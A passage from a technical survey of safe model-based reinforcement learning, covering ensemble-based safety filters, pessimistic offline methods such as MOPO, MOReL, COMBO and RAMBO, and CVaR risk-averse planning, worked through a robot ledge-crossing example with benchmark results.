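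The method uses conformal prediction to set a threshold with a known error rate from held-out data. For a robot that plays the block-stacking game Jenga, Seo and colleagues held out 30 trajectories. For each one, they found the level of disagreement that 90 per cent of its transitions stayed below. They set the threshold $\epsilon$ to the 28th smallest of these levels. If a new trajectory comes from the same distribution, there is at least a 90 per cent chance that at least 90 per cent of its transitions will have disagreement below $\epsilon$. This guarantee limits false alarms during familiar behaviour, but not the number of hazards the filter misses.

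The system treats a transition as a failure if either the failure classifier or the ensemble objects. With $\ell_z$ as the classifier's safety score, which is negative for failures, the combined score is

$$\ell(z,u) = \min\{\ell_z(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. Leaving out a discount used in training, the value of a state is

$$V(z,u) = \min\Big\{\ell(z,u),\; \max_a V(z',u')\Big\}.$$

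A negative value means even the best available actions lead to a failure or an unfamiliar transition. The filter checks the value of the state the proposed action would lead to and substitutes a safer action if that value is too low. Because the formula takes a minimum over time, a later return to familiar states does not cancel an earlier warning. This should help with the drift Berger and colleagues describe, if disagreement crosses the threshold before the rollout returns to familiar states.

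Seo and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car whose 1,000 training trajectories never entered the dangerous region. The filter classified states as safe or unsafe with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe states) of 94 per cent. A version that judged only whether each predicted latent state looked familiar reached 77 per cent, as one would expect if the model replaces unfamiliar outcomes with familiar ones. Raising the filter's threshold by 0.3 cut its accuracy to 71 per cent.

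The next task was to pull the middle block from a simulated stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues ran each filter from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Success without failure | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with networks that predict only a mean | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

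Treating unfamiliar transitions as failures prevented a third of the accidents that remained with the simpler filter, but required far more interventions. The last version had slightly fewer failures but ran out of time much more often. Seo and colleagues attribute this to the way it mixes randomness with lack of knowledge.

In a test on a real robot arm, UNISafe filtered replays of 50 action sequences that had previously collapsed a Jenga tower. The tower collapsed in 8 per cent of the replays, compared with 82 per cent with the filter that used only known failures. The training data included 90 failed attempts, and the blocks always had roughly the same arrangement, so the test covers new movements more than new situations. If the substitute action also causes too much disagreement, UNISafe can stop the robot and ask for help.

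UNISafe assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state. Seo and colleagues also warn that the world model can be wrong about transitions where the ensemble disagrees little, and that a separate ensemble may not reflect the world model's own uncertainty. The ensemble's Gaussian networks are poorly suited to outcome distributions with several peaks, and the filter uses the expected safety violation rather than the worst outcome.

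Because of the last limit, the filter can let the robot onto the ledge even when the model has learned the risk correctly. Suppose the robot has the third log, and its model predicts falls at the right rate. Every network agrees about the crossing, so the disagreement test doesn't flag it. If a safe crossing scores +1 and a fall scores −1, the average score is 0.998, which passes because the filter's threshold is about 0.1 or less.

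### Shared data, independent members and ensemble size

Errors that all the networks share do not appear as disagreement. The networks may have the same gap in their data or the same unsuitable output distribution, such as a single Gaussian. Singh found that, for one-step predictions, even networks trained entirely separately had a mean squared error 2.6 times as large as their spread implied. The ratio was 7.6 for networks that shared most of their parameters. Both figures come from only four held-out trajectories.

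In a larger comparison with 20 trajectories, separate training improved the ratio of error to spread by a factor of 1.8 at 100 steps. But the separate networks had more parameters in total, and Singh could no longer confirm the benefit after matching the capacity. Changing the rollout made a clearer difference. The published model feeds the average of its five predictions back to every predictor, which keeps pulling their predictions together. When each predictor instead continued from its own output, as in the PETS variant with fixed networks, the share of errors within one predicted standard deviation rose from 4.6 to 33 per cent.

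The best evidence on ensemble size comes from networks that predict value instead of the next state. In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) trained agents on fixed datasets and lowered each action's estimated value when the networks disagreed. Increasing the ensemble from 4 to 64 networks raised the score from 47 to 73 in one large maze and from 58 to 71 in another. The larger ensemble made no noticeable difference on simpler walking and running tasks, where the data covered a narrow range of behaviour.

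In that study, the independence of the value networks mattered more than their number. A common shortcut trains every network toward the same deliberately low target. Ghasemipour and colleagues proved that this can make the value estimates optimistic instead of cautious, and it failed in the mazes with both 4 and 64 networks. Ensembles that save compute by sharing most of one network were also unreliable there. These results may not apply directly to world models, which learn from recorded next states instead of their own value estimates.

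On the ledge, a larger ensemble helps only if the log contains a fall. If there is one fall in 1,000 crossings, two bootstrapped networks both train without it 14 per cent of the time, while five all do so less than 1 per cent of the time. If the log contains no falls, 64 networks agree as completely as two. An engineer with such a log would gain more from recording crossings in new conditions, or from writing a rule about loose stones, than from training more networks on the same data.

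## Penalising and bounding model error: pessimistic model-based reinforcement learning

Even with a large ensemble, the planner needs a way to handle actions the model may be wrong about. Random errors are enough to cause model exploitation. If 100 routes are equally good and the model's estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 units, the route that looks best will look about 12.5 units better than it is. Pessimistic methods lower the predicted return wherever the model might be wrong, so an action must still look good after that reduction to be chosen.

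Most of these methods come from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy from a fixed log. The agent can't try the policy out during training, so it gets no new data with which to correct the model.

### MOPO: subtracting a penalty from the reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, start from an exact expression for the model's optimism. Let $V$ be the true value function of a policy. The model overstates the policy's return by the discounted sum, along the model's own rollouts, of

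$$\gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat T}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{T}[V(s')]\big).$$

In the ledge example, without discounting, a model with $q = 0$ overestimates the shortcut's value by $10{,}000 \times 0.001 = 10$ units, giving +1 instead of −9.

Nobody can compute this expression without knowing $T$, so MOPO replaces it with an upper limit. Let $u(s,a)$ be at least as large as the distance between the model's distribution and the true one, and let $\lambda$ be the most that one unit of distance can change the value. Then

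$$J_T(\pi) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat T}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

MOPO trains its policy on the penalised reward $r - \lambda u$, and so maximises a lower bound on the true return. If $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the discounted sum of $u$ along the rollouts of a policy $\pi$, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J_T(\hat\pi) \ge \max_\pi \big\{J_T(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\big\}.$$

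The model is usually accurate where the log has plenty of data, so MOPO should do about as well as the policy that collected the log, or better.

The guarantee assumes that $u$ bounds the error for every state and action. With $\lambda = 10{,}000$, a correct $u$ of 0.001 would lower the shortcut's value to −9. In practice, Yu and colleagues use the largest standard deviation predicted by any network in the ensemble as $u$. They acknowledge that this choice has no theoretical guarantee, and they leave the user to choose $\lambda$. The resulting penalty also applies to randomness that the model has learned correctly.

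After 1,000 crossings without a fall, the networks predict the same 10 centimetres of noise on the ledge as on the path. Each step therefore incurs the same penalty, and the shortcut's total penalty may even be lower because it has fewer steps. A penalty based on ensemble disagreement does no better, since every network estimates $q = 0$.

### MOReL and truncated rollouts

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a hard boundary instead. It calls a state-action pair "known" if the model's total variation error there is guaranteed to be at most $\alpha$. This error is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the environment give to any event. Every unknown pair leads to a state called HALT, where the agent stays and receives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step. In the practical version, a pair is unknown if the predictions of any two of four networks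 differ by more than a tuned threshold.

If the starting distribution is accurate, a policy's value in this pessimistic model exceeds its true value by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha.$$

A model that omits the fall has an error of 0.001 on the ledge, so with $\alpha = 0.001$ the crossing counts as known. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a largest penalty of 10,000, the guarantee then allows the model to overestimate the return by up to 198,000. $\alpha$ has to be smaller than the probability of the fall to exclude such a model.

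MOPO's softer penalty lets a policy cross a short unfamiliar stretch and return to familiar states, while MOReL ends the rollout as soon as it reaches unfamiliar states. Some methods also end the rollout but apply no penalty. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this is equivalent to a MOReL-style model whose halting state has a reward of zero. Zero is pessimistic only if the agent would otherwise have earned a positive return from that point on. If the rollout stops just after the robot collects its 1 unit for taking the shortcut, it leaves out the 10,000-unit loss, and the shortcut's estimated return is still +1.

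MBPO's short rollouts limit how far errors can build up, but they do not restore a fall that the model fails to predict in a single step. Cutting rollouts short can still be essential when errors do build up. In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) added a planner to policies already trained with MBPO, then changed the physics of the test environment. The planner assumed that each predicted state would shift slightly for the worse, and it cut rollouts short when the ensemble's predictions disagreed. On a simulated reaching task, the planner did better than the original policy, but it did worse than the original policy when it did not cut rollouts short.

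### COMBO and RAMBO: pessimism without an uncertainty estimate

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, found uncertainty estimates unreliable and did without them. COMBO learns $Q(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ and then following the policy. It adds this term to the usual loss:

$$\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{model rollouts}}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[Q(s,a)]\Big).$$

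Training lowers the values of actions that are more common in the rollouts than in the log and raises the values of those more common in the log.

COMBO extends a method called CQL, which has no world model. *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) works out the measure of uncertainty implied by CQL's penalty:

$$u(s,a) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathcal{D}}(a \mid s)} - 1,$$

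where $\pi_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the policy that collected the log. If half the recorded trips used the ledge and the new policy always does, $u$ is 1, whether the log contains 2,000 trips or 2 million. If every recorded trip used the ledge, $u$ is 0. This kind of penalty therefore depends on how often the robot chose the ledge, not on how much evidence the log provides about falls.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, train the model against the policy. Their objective is

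$$\max_\pi \min_{\hat T \in \mathcal{M}} J_{\hat T}(\pi), \qquad \mathcal{M} = \Big\{\hat T : \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\hat T_{\mathrm{ML}}, \hat T)^2\big] \le \xi\Big\},$$

where $\hat T_{\mathrm{ML}}$ is the maximum likelihood model and TV is total variation. The adversarial model has to stay close to $\hat T_{\mathrm{ML}}$ on the log but is free elsewhere. If the set contains the true dynamics, the worst-case value is a lower bound on the true one.

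In principle, this could protect the robot even if the log contains no falls. If the log contains only crossings and $\xi$ is one in a million, the adversary can raise $q$ from 0 to 0.001. If crossings make up 1 per cent of the log, it can raise $q$ to 0.01.

The practical algorithm is less likely to find the fall. It alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the model's parameters $\phi$ to reduce the policy's value, using the gradient

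$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat T_\phi}\Big[\big(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)\,\nabla_\phi \log \hat T_\phi(s',r \mid s,a)\Big].$$

Descending this gradient makes worse-than-expected outcomes more likely, but only among outcomes the model samples, and a model with $q = 0$ never samples a fall. The value function also needs to assign a low value to lying at the bottom, which it can't learn from a log without falls.

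### What fall-free crossings can rule out

A confidence bound avoids this difficulty because the absence of falls is itself evidence. The 95 per cent upper limit introduced earlier is the risk at which $n$ independent crossings would have a 5 per cent chance of including no fall:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With this limit, the robot still takes the detour after 1,000 crossings without a fall. The limit drops to 1 in 10,000 only after about 30,000 such crossings. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000, the probability of 30,000 crossings without a fall is about 1 in 10 trillion.

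A planner that chooses among many actions needs higher limits, because some 95 per cent limits will be too low and the planner will favour the actions with those limits. To be 95 per cent sure that all of 1,000 such limits hold at once, the engineer can replace $3/n$ with $\ln(1{,}000/0.05)/n \approx 9.9/n$.

Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a more general limit, on the error of the whole transition distribution:

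$$u(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal{S}|}{8\,n(s,a)}\ln\frac{4|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}}.$$

Here $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the log contains that state and action, $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The limit shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$. The last row of the table uses two states, two actions and $\delta = 0.05$.

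| Allowance for error | Value of the shortcut after 1,000 fall-free crossings | Fall-free crossings needed before the robot takes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| None, or ensemble disagreement | +1 | none |
| 95% limit on the fall rate | −29 | 30,000 |
| The same, for 1,000 hazards at once | −98 | 99,000 |
| General limit on the transition error | −380 | 144 million |

The limit on the fall rate works only because someone has identified the fall as a hazard, set its penalty at 10,000 units and judged that the detour has no drop. If the engineer instead assumed that an unspecified disaster with the same penalty could happen on any route, the detour would have a value of −30 after 1,000 safe trips, and the shortcut, at −29, would again look better.

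### Adding the penalty to a predicted cost

When an accident has no agreed price in units of reward, an engineer can instead set a limit on a separate cost, such as the expected number of falls. The method of Ma and colleagues, called CAP, maximises reward subject to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat T}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t) + \kappa\,u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big] \le C,$$

where $c$ is the predicted cost, $C$ is the limit and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the penalty bounds the effect of the model's error, any policy that meets this condition also meets the real limit. The provable version is often so strict that no policy qualifies, so CAP adjusts $\kappa$ after each real episode:

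$$\kappa \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \kappa + \eta\,(J_c - C)\big),$$

where $J_c$ is the cost the agent actually incurred and $\eta$ is a step size.

In 100 small random grid worlds, CAP never broke the limit during training, while versions with a fixed $\kappa$ did. With CAP, a simulated running robot broke its speed limit in an average of 1.7 of its 100 training episodes. A method without a world model needed 1,000 episodes to reach a similar return, and broke the limit in 108 of them. In a racing game where the car was never supposed to skid, CAP still broke the limit in about 93 of 200 episodes.

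CAP's adjustment of the penalty weight $\kappa$ suits frequent, minor violations. If the limit is one fall in 10,000 crossings, every safe crossing lowers $\kappa$ slightly, and a fall raises it by about 10,000 times as much. The penalty can therefore shrink to zero before the first fall, and CAP finds the right strength only through real falls.

### How far ahead an imperfect model can plan

The theory of exploitable models suggests limiting the planning horizon instead of adding a penalty. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that limiting the choice to near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not prevent the model from reversing the order of some pair. A short enough horizon does prevent large reversals. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $\delta$ is now the model's largest total variation error for any state and action. No reversal can exceed a tolerance $\varepsilon$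 if

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \le \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

The left side is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter to the planner. A simpler, stricter condition is that the horizon be shorter than $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$.

Rewards on the ledge span about 10,000 units, so a tolerance of 1 unit corresponds to $\varepsilon = 0.0001$. With $\delta = 0.001$, the safe horizon is only 1.09 steps. A safe horizon of 10 steps would require the model's probabilities to be accurate to within about one in a million everywhere.

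The short horizon prevents a reversal on the ledge by discounting most of the loss. A horizon of 1.09 steps means a discount factor of about 0.08. If the penalty for falling arrives one step after the gain, even a planner with the true model values the shortcut at about +0.16 and takes it. Both models now lead to the same choice, but the robot still falls once in 1,000 crossings.

### Changing the policy in small steps

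*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) limits how much the policy can change at each update. Safe policy improvement (SPI) aims to make each new policy at least nearly as good as the last. The paper's theorem requires the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one to stay between $2-C$ and $C$, where $C$ is here a number between 1 and $1/\gamma$. The policy's true improvement is then at least its improvement in the model minus an error term $\zeta$, proportional to the model's average error on data from the current policy.

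With $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy that takes the shortcut on 1 per cent of trips would need about 390 updates to take it on half of them, and about 775 to take it on 99 per cent. The robot collects real data between updates, so the data would probably include a fall before the policy took the shortcut regularly. Because the method relies on a fall to reveal the risk, it is unsuitable if a single fall destroys the robot.

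The formal guarantee gives little protection against a rare catastrophe because $\zeta$ depends on average error. With the constants Delgrange and colleagues give for discrete latent states, $\zeta$ is at least 400,000 units if the policy crosses the ledge once per episode and the model omits the fall.

The DeepSPI experiments give better evidence that the method preserves important distinctions in the latent state. In a small maze, two similar-looking cells require different actions. Moving up gives a bonus in the common cell but a very large loss in the rare one. PPO, a standard method without a world model, mapped both cells to the same latent state and reached a return of about 4.8. DeepSPI mapped them to different latent states and reached about 8.

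DeepSPI also outperformed PPO overall on 57 Atari games with added randomness. In these tests, the policy learned from real experience, and the world model was used to improve the latent state. A variant that trained the policy on imagined rollouts had a lower median score than the baselines.

### Benchmark results and the price of caution

Researchers usually compare offline methods on D4RL, a collection of fixed datasets that includes data from three simulated running and hopping robots. A score of 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert. In Kidambi and colleagues' comparison, MOReL averaged 64.4 and MOPO 36.6 over 12 datasets, although MOPO did better on all four from the "cheetah" robot. COMBO later scored best on 9 of the 12 in its own paper's comparison.

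A penalty can also hurt performance. On a dataset of expert and mediocre hopping, MOPO scored 23.7, compared with 56.0 for the same kind of training without a penalty and 111.9 for imitating the data. But a moderate penalty can still allow useful new behaviour. When the task was to make the cheetah jump using only data from running, MOPO achieved a return of 4,017, compared with 2,971 without the penalty and 1,809 for the best recorded episode.

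*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared several penalties. In the paper's example, the variance of the ensemble's predictions followed the true error most closely. Longer rollouts with larger penalties typically improved performance. Successful penalties could still be small far from the data, because they measured expected model error rather than unfamiliarity.

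The right penalty strength varies between tasks. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) penalised disagreement among value networks, without a world model. Adding the penalty with a weight of 1 lowered the score from 82.5 to 77.4 on a walking dataset and from 58.1 to 13.7 on a hopping one. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the drop on the hopping task is large.

*Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (2023) describes the two extremes of the penalty. A planner with no penalty relies on the model completely, while one with an infinite penalty ignores reward and stays near the data, which amounts to imitation if the data came from an expert. In the ledge example, a robot imitating a log of 1,000 safe crossings would cross again.

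Choosing a strength between these extremes is difficult without real trials. Yu, Kumar and colleagues note that earlier work commonly tuned such settings by running policies in the real environment, which defeats the purpose of learning offline. COMBO instead selects the settings that give the lowest value of its penalty term, because a low value suggests that the method is not overestimating unfamiliar actions. This rule needs no real trials, but it cannot reveal a hazard missing from the log.

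A cautious policy keeps losing reward when the unfamiliar action is in fact good. If every stone on the ledge were firm, a robot following the 95 per cent limit would give up 1 unit on each trip and never make the 30,000 crossings it would need before choosing the ledge. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any offline method must lose some reward this way if the best policy uses states and actions missing from the log.

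The benchmark scores give little information about rare disasters, because the simulated robots have almost no randomness and the scores are average returns over episodes. A policy that scored 100 in 999 runs, then fell and scored 0 in one more, would still average 99.9.

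## Planning for the worst imagined outcomes: CVaR and distributional methods

A penalty on model error makes a planner cautious where the model may be wrong. A planner can also be cautious about bad outcomes that the model predicts correctly. To do this, it usually maximises conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of imagined outcomes, instead of the average over all of them.

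To plan for the worst imagined outcomes, the planner needs the model's full distribution of outcomes. *MDN-VJEPA* (2026) points out that the same trained model can lead to different decisions depending on whether the planner uses this distribution or only its mean.

### Computing CVaR from imagined returns

Suppose the planner imagines 1,000 crossings of the ledge and one of them ends in a fall. The returns are −9,999 once and +1 the other 999 times. For $\alpha = 5\%$, the planner averages the 50 lowest:

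$$\frac{-9{,}999 + 49 \times 1}{50} = -199.$$

The average of all 1,000 returns is −9, which is also the CVaR at $\alpha = 100\%$.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expected Values*, give the formula for returns with unequal probabilities. Sort the returns so that $x_1 \le x_2 \le \dots$, with probabilities $w_1, w_2, \dots$, and let $k$ be the first position where the running total of probability reaches $\alpha$. Then

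$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\sum_{i<k} w_i x_i + \Big(\alpha - \sum_{i<k} w_i\Big)\,x_k\right).$$

The last term counts only as much of $x_k$ as it takes to fill the worst fraction exactly.

### The dual form and its limit

CVaR can also be written as an ordinary expectation under altered probabilities:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_{\xi} \sum_i w_i\, \xi_i\, x_i, \qquad 0 \le \xi_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha}, \qquad \sum_i w_i\, \xi_i = 1.$$

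An imaginary opponent tries to make the average outcome as low as possible by multiplying each outcome's probability by $\xi_i$, which can be at most $1/\alpha$. The opponent does best by applying the full factor of $1/\alpha$ to the worst outcome, then the next worst, and so on until the new probabilities add up to 1. All the better outcomes get zero probability. The outcomes that were raised had a total probability of $\alpha$ originally, so the new average is the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$.

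At $\alpha = 5\%$, the limit is a factor of 20. If the model gives the fall a probability of one in a million, the opponent can raise it to at most 20 in a million. The shortcut then scores $1 - 10{,}000 \times 0.00002 = 0.8$, and the robot takes it.

| Level $\alpha$ | Largest factor | Shortcut's score, $q = 0$ | $q$ = 1/1,000,000 | $q$ = 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (expected value) | 1 | +1 | +0.99 | −9 |
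| 5% | 20 | +1 | +0.8 | −199 |
| 1% | 100 | +1 | 0 | −999 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | +1 | −9 | −9,999 |

When $q = 0$, every imagined crossing returns +1, so no risk level helps. Risk aversion can only increase the weight given to hazards that the model already includes.

The amplification still helps when the model only understates a risk. At $\alpha = 5\%$, the robot takes the shortcut once $q$ falls below 5 in a million, so the model can understate the true risk almost 200-fold before the robot makes that choice. With expected value, the margin is almost tenfold. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) uses the same effect to train a driving planner. Its world model supplies two possible branches for each scene, and if the worse one has a probability $p$ below $\alpha$, it gets a weight of $p/\alpha$ in training.

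### Risk over an episode and risk at each step

A planner can apply CVaR once, to the return of the whole episode. This is static risk. Alternatively, it can apply CVaR at every step, to the reward plus the value of the next state:

$$V(s) = \max_a \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[r + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

Researchers call this version dynamic, nested or iterated CVaR. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) uses the dual form to show that planning with it is equivalent to planning for expected value under a worst-case transition distribution. The altered probabilities still add up to 1, so they are a valid model of the environment.

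Static and per-step CVaR can lead the robot to choose different routes. Suppose a fall takes two events. The stone shifts with probability 1 in 1,000 and, once shifted, gives way with probability 1 in 1,000. The robot can't turn back. The total risk is one in a million, so static CVaR at 5 per cent gives the shortcut +0.8, as before. Per-step CVaR raises each of the two probabilities to 1 in 50. The combined risk becomes 1 in 2,500 and the score falls to −3, so the robot takes the detour. If the model had described the same fall as a single event, per-step CVaR would also have given +0.8, so the per-step score depends on how finely the model divides time.

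Static risk has a different drawback, called time inconsistency. Suppose the robot's battery fails at the start of 5 per cent of trips, with a loss of 20,000 units each time. These trips make up the entire worst 5 per cent, so a fall on any other trip does not affect the static CVaR calculated at the start. But a robot that recalculates at the ledge gets a CVaR of −199 for crossing and does not cross. An optimal policy for static risk may therefore have to remember what happened earlier in the episode, which makes it harder to compute.

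In the battery example, crossing and not crossing have the same CVaR at the start. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, shows that several policies can share the best possible CVaR, and proposes choosing the one with the highest expected value.

### 1R2R: sampling the bad successors

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, introduced 1R2R, which builds per-step CVaR into the imagined rollouts of an offline method. It works as follows:

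1. Train seven Gaussian networks on the log and keep the five that predict held-out transitions best.
2. Start a rollout from a recorded state and let the current policy choose an action.
3. Draw ten candidate next states from the ensemble.
4. Rank them with the learned value function and shift probability toward the worst. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the worst five get a probability of 1/5 each and the other five get zero.
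5. Pick the next state with these probabilities, store the transition, and continue for one or five steps.
6. Train the policy and the value function on an even mix of stored and real transitions, then repeat.

The ten candidates differ both because each network predicts noise and because the networks disagree. Let $\sigma_A$ be the standard deviation of the noise and $\sigma_E$ that of the networks' mean predictions. If both are Gaussian and the value changes by $K$ per unit of state, the CVaR of the next state's value at $\alpha = 5\%$ is

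$$V(\mu) - 2.06\,|K|\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_E^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the average predicted state. The policy therefore avoids both random outcomes and unfamiliar actions, without a separate penalty for either.

The D4RL benchmarks are deterministic, so only the aversion to unfamiliar actions matters there. With data from half-trained policies, 1R2R scored 74.5, 80.2 and 63.9 on the three simulated robots, compared with 42.3, 28.0 and 17.8 for MOPO. RAMBO, the earlier adversarial method, scored higher than both, at 77.6, 92.8 and 86.9. When Rigter and colleagues removed the reweighting from 1R2R, training diverged on several datasets.

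Two other tasks are stochastic. In one, the agent has to convert a sum of money before a deadline while the exchange rate fluctuates. In the other, it sets the doses of two HIV drugs whose effectiveness varies. The comparison included CODAC, a risk-averse method that doesn't use a world model. The scores use D4RL's scale.

| Method | Currency, worst 10% of runs | Currency, average | HIV, worst 10% of runs | HIV, average |
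|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| 1R2R without reweighting | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| MOPO | 55.0 | 64.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RAMBO | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |
| CODAC (model-free) | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |
| CQL (model-free) | 41.7 | 89.4 | 27.2 | 63.5 |

On the currency task, reweighting doubled the score on the worst runs but lowered the average by about a fifth. The HIV task showed no such trade-off, and RAMBO, which does not optimize for the tail of the return distribution, did almost as well there as 1R2R.

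The results were weaker on walking and hopping robots that received random pushes. Rigter and colleagues describe 1R2R as the best method for the worst 10 per cent of runs on two of the three kinds of dataset. But when their scores are averaged over the four datasets of each kind, 1R2R beat CQL only on data saved during training, by 42.9 to 31.5. It lost by 31.2 to 36.8 on data from half-trained policies and by 36.6 to 58.9 on data from both half-trained and expert policies.

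None of this tests a 1-in-1,000 disaster. For the robots, the "worst 10 per cent" meant the worst two of 20 episodes. Rigter and colleagues also chose $\alpha$ from 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 by running policies in the real environment, and even the most cautious setting can at most double a probability in one step. The networks' predictions are also Gaussian, so they would blur the fall into ordinary noise before the reweighting could make it more likely. Rigter and colleagues name models that can predict distributions with several peaks as an obvious next step.

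### Two-peaked noise at the waterfall

The canoeing task that Depeweg and colleagues used shows why the peaks matter. The river is 5 units long, and the reward at each step is minus the distance to the waterfall, so going over it and starting again gives −5. Suppose the canoeist is in the middle of the river, 2 units from the edge. The published equations give these results one step ahead:

| | Don't paddle | Paddle upstream |
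|---|---|---|
| Chance of going over | 12.5% | 0 |
| Average reward | −2.16 | −2.5 |
| Average of the worst 10% | −5 | −4.3 |

A planner that maximises average reward lets the canoe drift, while one that maximises CVaR at 10 per cent paddles upstream. Replacing each distribution with a single Gaussian of the same mean and variance would shrink the upstream option's CVaR advantage from 0.7 to about 0.14, and a small model error could then reverse the choice.

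The policies that Depeweg and colleagues trained on this task maximised average reward, so their scores don't measure caution. A follow-up, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, added a risk term to the expected cost:

$$\mathbb{E}[C] + \sum_t \sqrt{w_E^2\,\sigma_{E,t}^2 + w_A^2\,\sigma_{A,t}^2}.$$

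Here $\sigma_{E,t}$ and $\sigma_{A,t}$ are the epistemic and aleatoric standard deviations of the cost at step $t$, and the user sets the weights $w_E$ and $w_A$. On a simulated industrial plant, penalising epistemic uncertainty alone gave the best trade-off between cost and model error. On a wind turbine simulator, the best trade-off also required a heavy penalty on aleatoric uncertainty, because turbulence raises the average cost there. 1R2R uses a single setting for both kinds of uncertainty, so it can't weight them separately.

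Unusually high returns increase the standard deviation just as unusually low ones do, whereas CVaR depends only on the lowest returns. With $q$ at one in a million, the shortcut's return has a standard deviation of 10 units, so a penalty weight of 1 is enough to make the robot take the detour. The same penalty would apply to a one-in-a-million chance of gaining 10,000 units.

### Distributions over returns and over models

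Distributional reinforcement learning trains a network to predict the distribution of possible returns instead of their average. In one test in *Value Flows* (2025), the agent can accept a highly variable reward at the end of a chain of states or avoid it by choosing "replace". The policy with the best average return accepts the reward, while the best policy for CVaR at 10 per cent avoids it. Ordinary Q-learning, which learns only averages, quickly found the policy with the best average but could not learn the one that was best for CVaR.

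A model-based agent can also learn how much its estimate of the average return varies between plausible models. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call this the value distribution. On the ledge, it is very different from the distribution of returns. After 100,000 crossings with 100 falls, the shortcut's value is −9, give or take 1, across plausible models, so the CVaR of the value distribution at 5 per cent is about −11. This accounts for the robot's uncertainty about the average return. Individual crossings still return +1 or −9,999, and the CVaR of those returns is −199 because it accounts for the chance of falling on any one crossing.

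EQR, a method from Luis and colleagues, draws one network from an ensemble and uses it for a whole rollout. It averages over that network's random outcomes, so the resulting values vary only because the networks differ. It then learns quantiles of these values. For the 5 per cent quantile, EQR raises its estimate by 0.05 of a step for each sampled value above the estimate and lowers it by 0.95 of a step for each value below. The estimate settles where 5 per cent of samples are lower.

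EQR had the best or a comparable final score on 13 of 16 simulated control tasks. It can maximise CVaR, but the experiments used either the mean or an optimistic objective that rewards uncertainty. They therefore show that learning the distribution helps an agent learn, but not that it makes the agent safer. In a small grid world, EQR's errors were typically largest at the extreme quantiles, the ones a cautious planner needs.

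Quantiles can also miss a rare event completely. If a network stores 100 evenly spaced quantiles of the return, the lowest is at 0.5 per cent. Falls make up only 0.1 per cent of crossings, so all 100 quantiles are +1, and the CVaR calculated from them is also +1.

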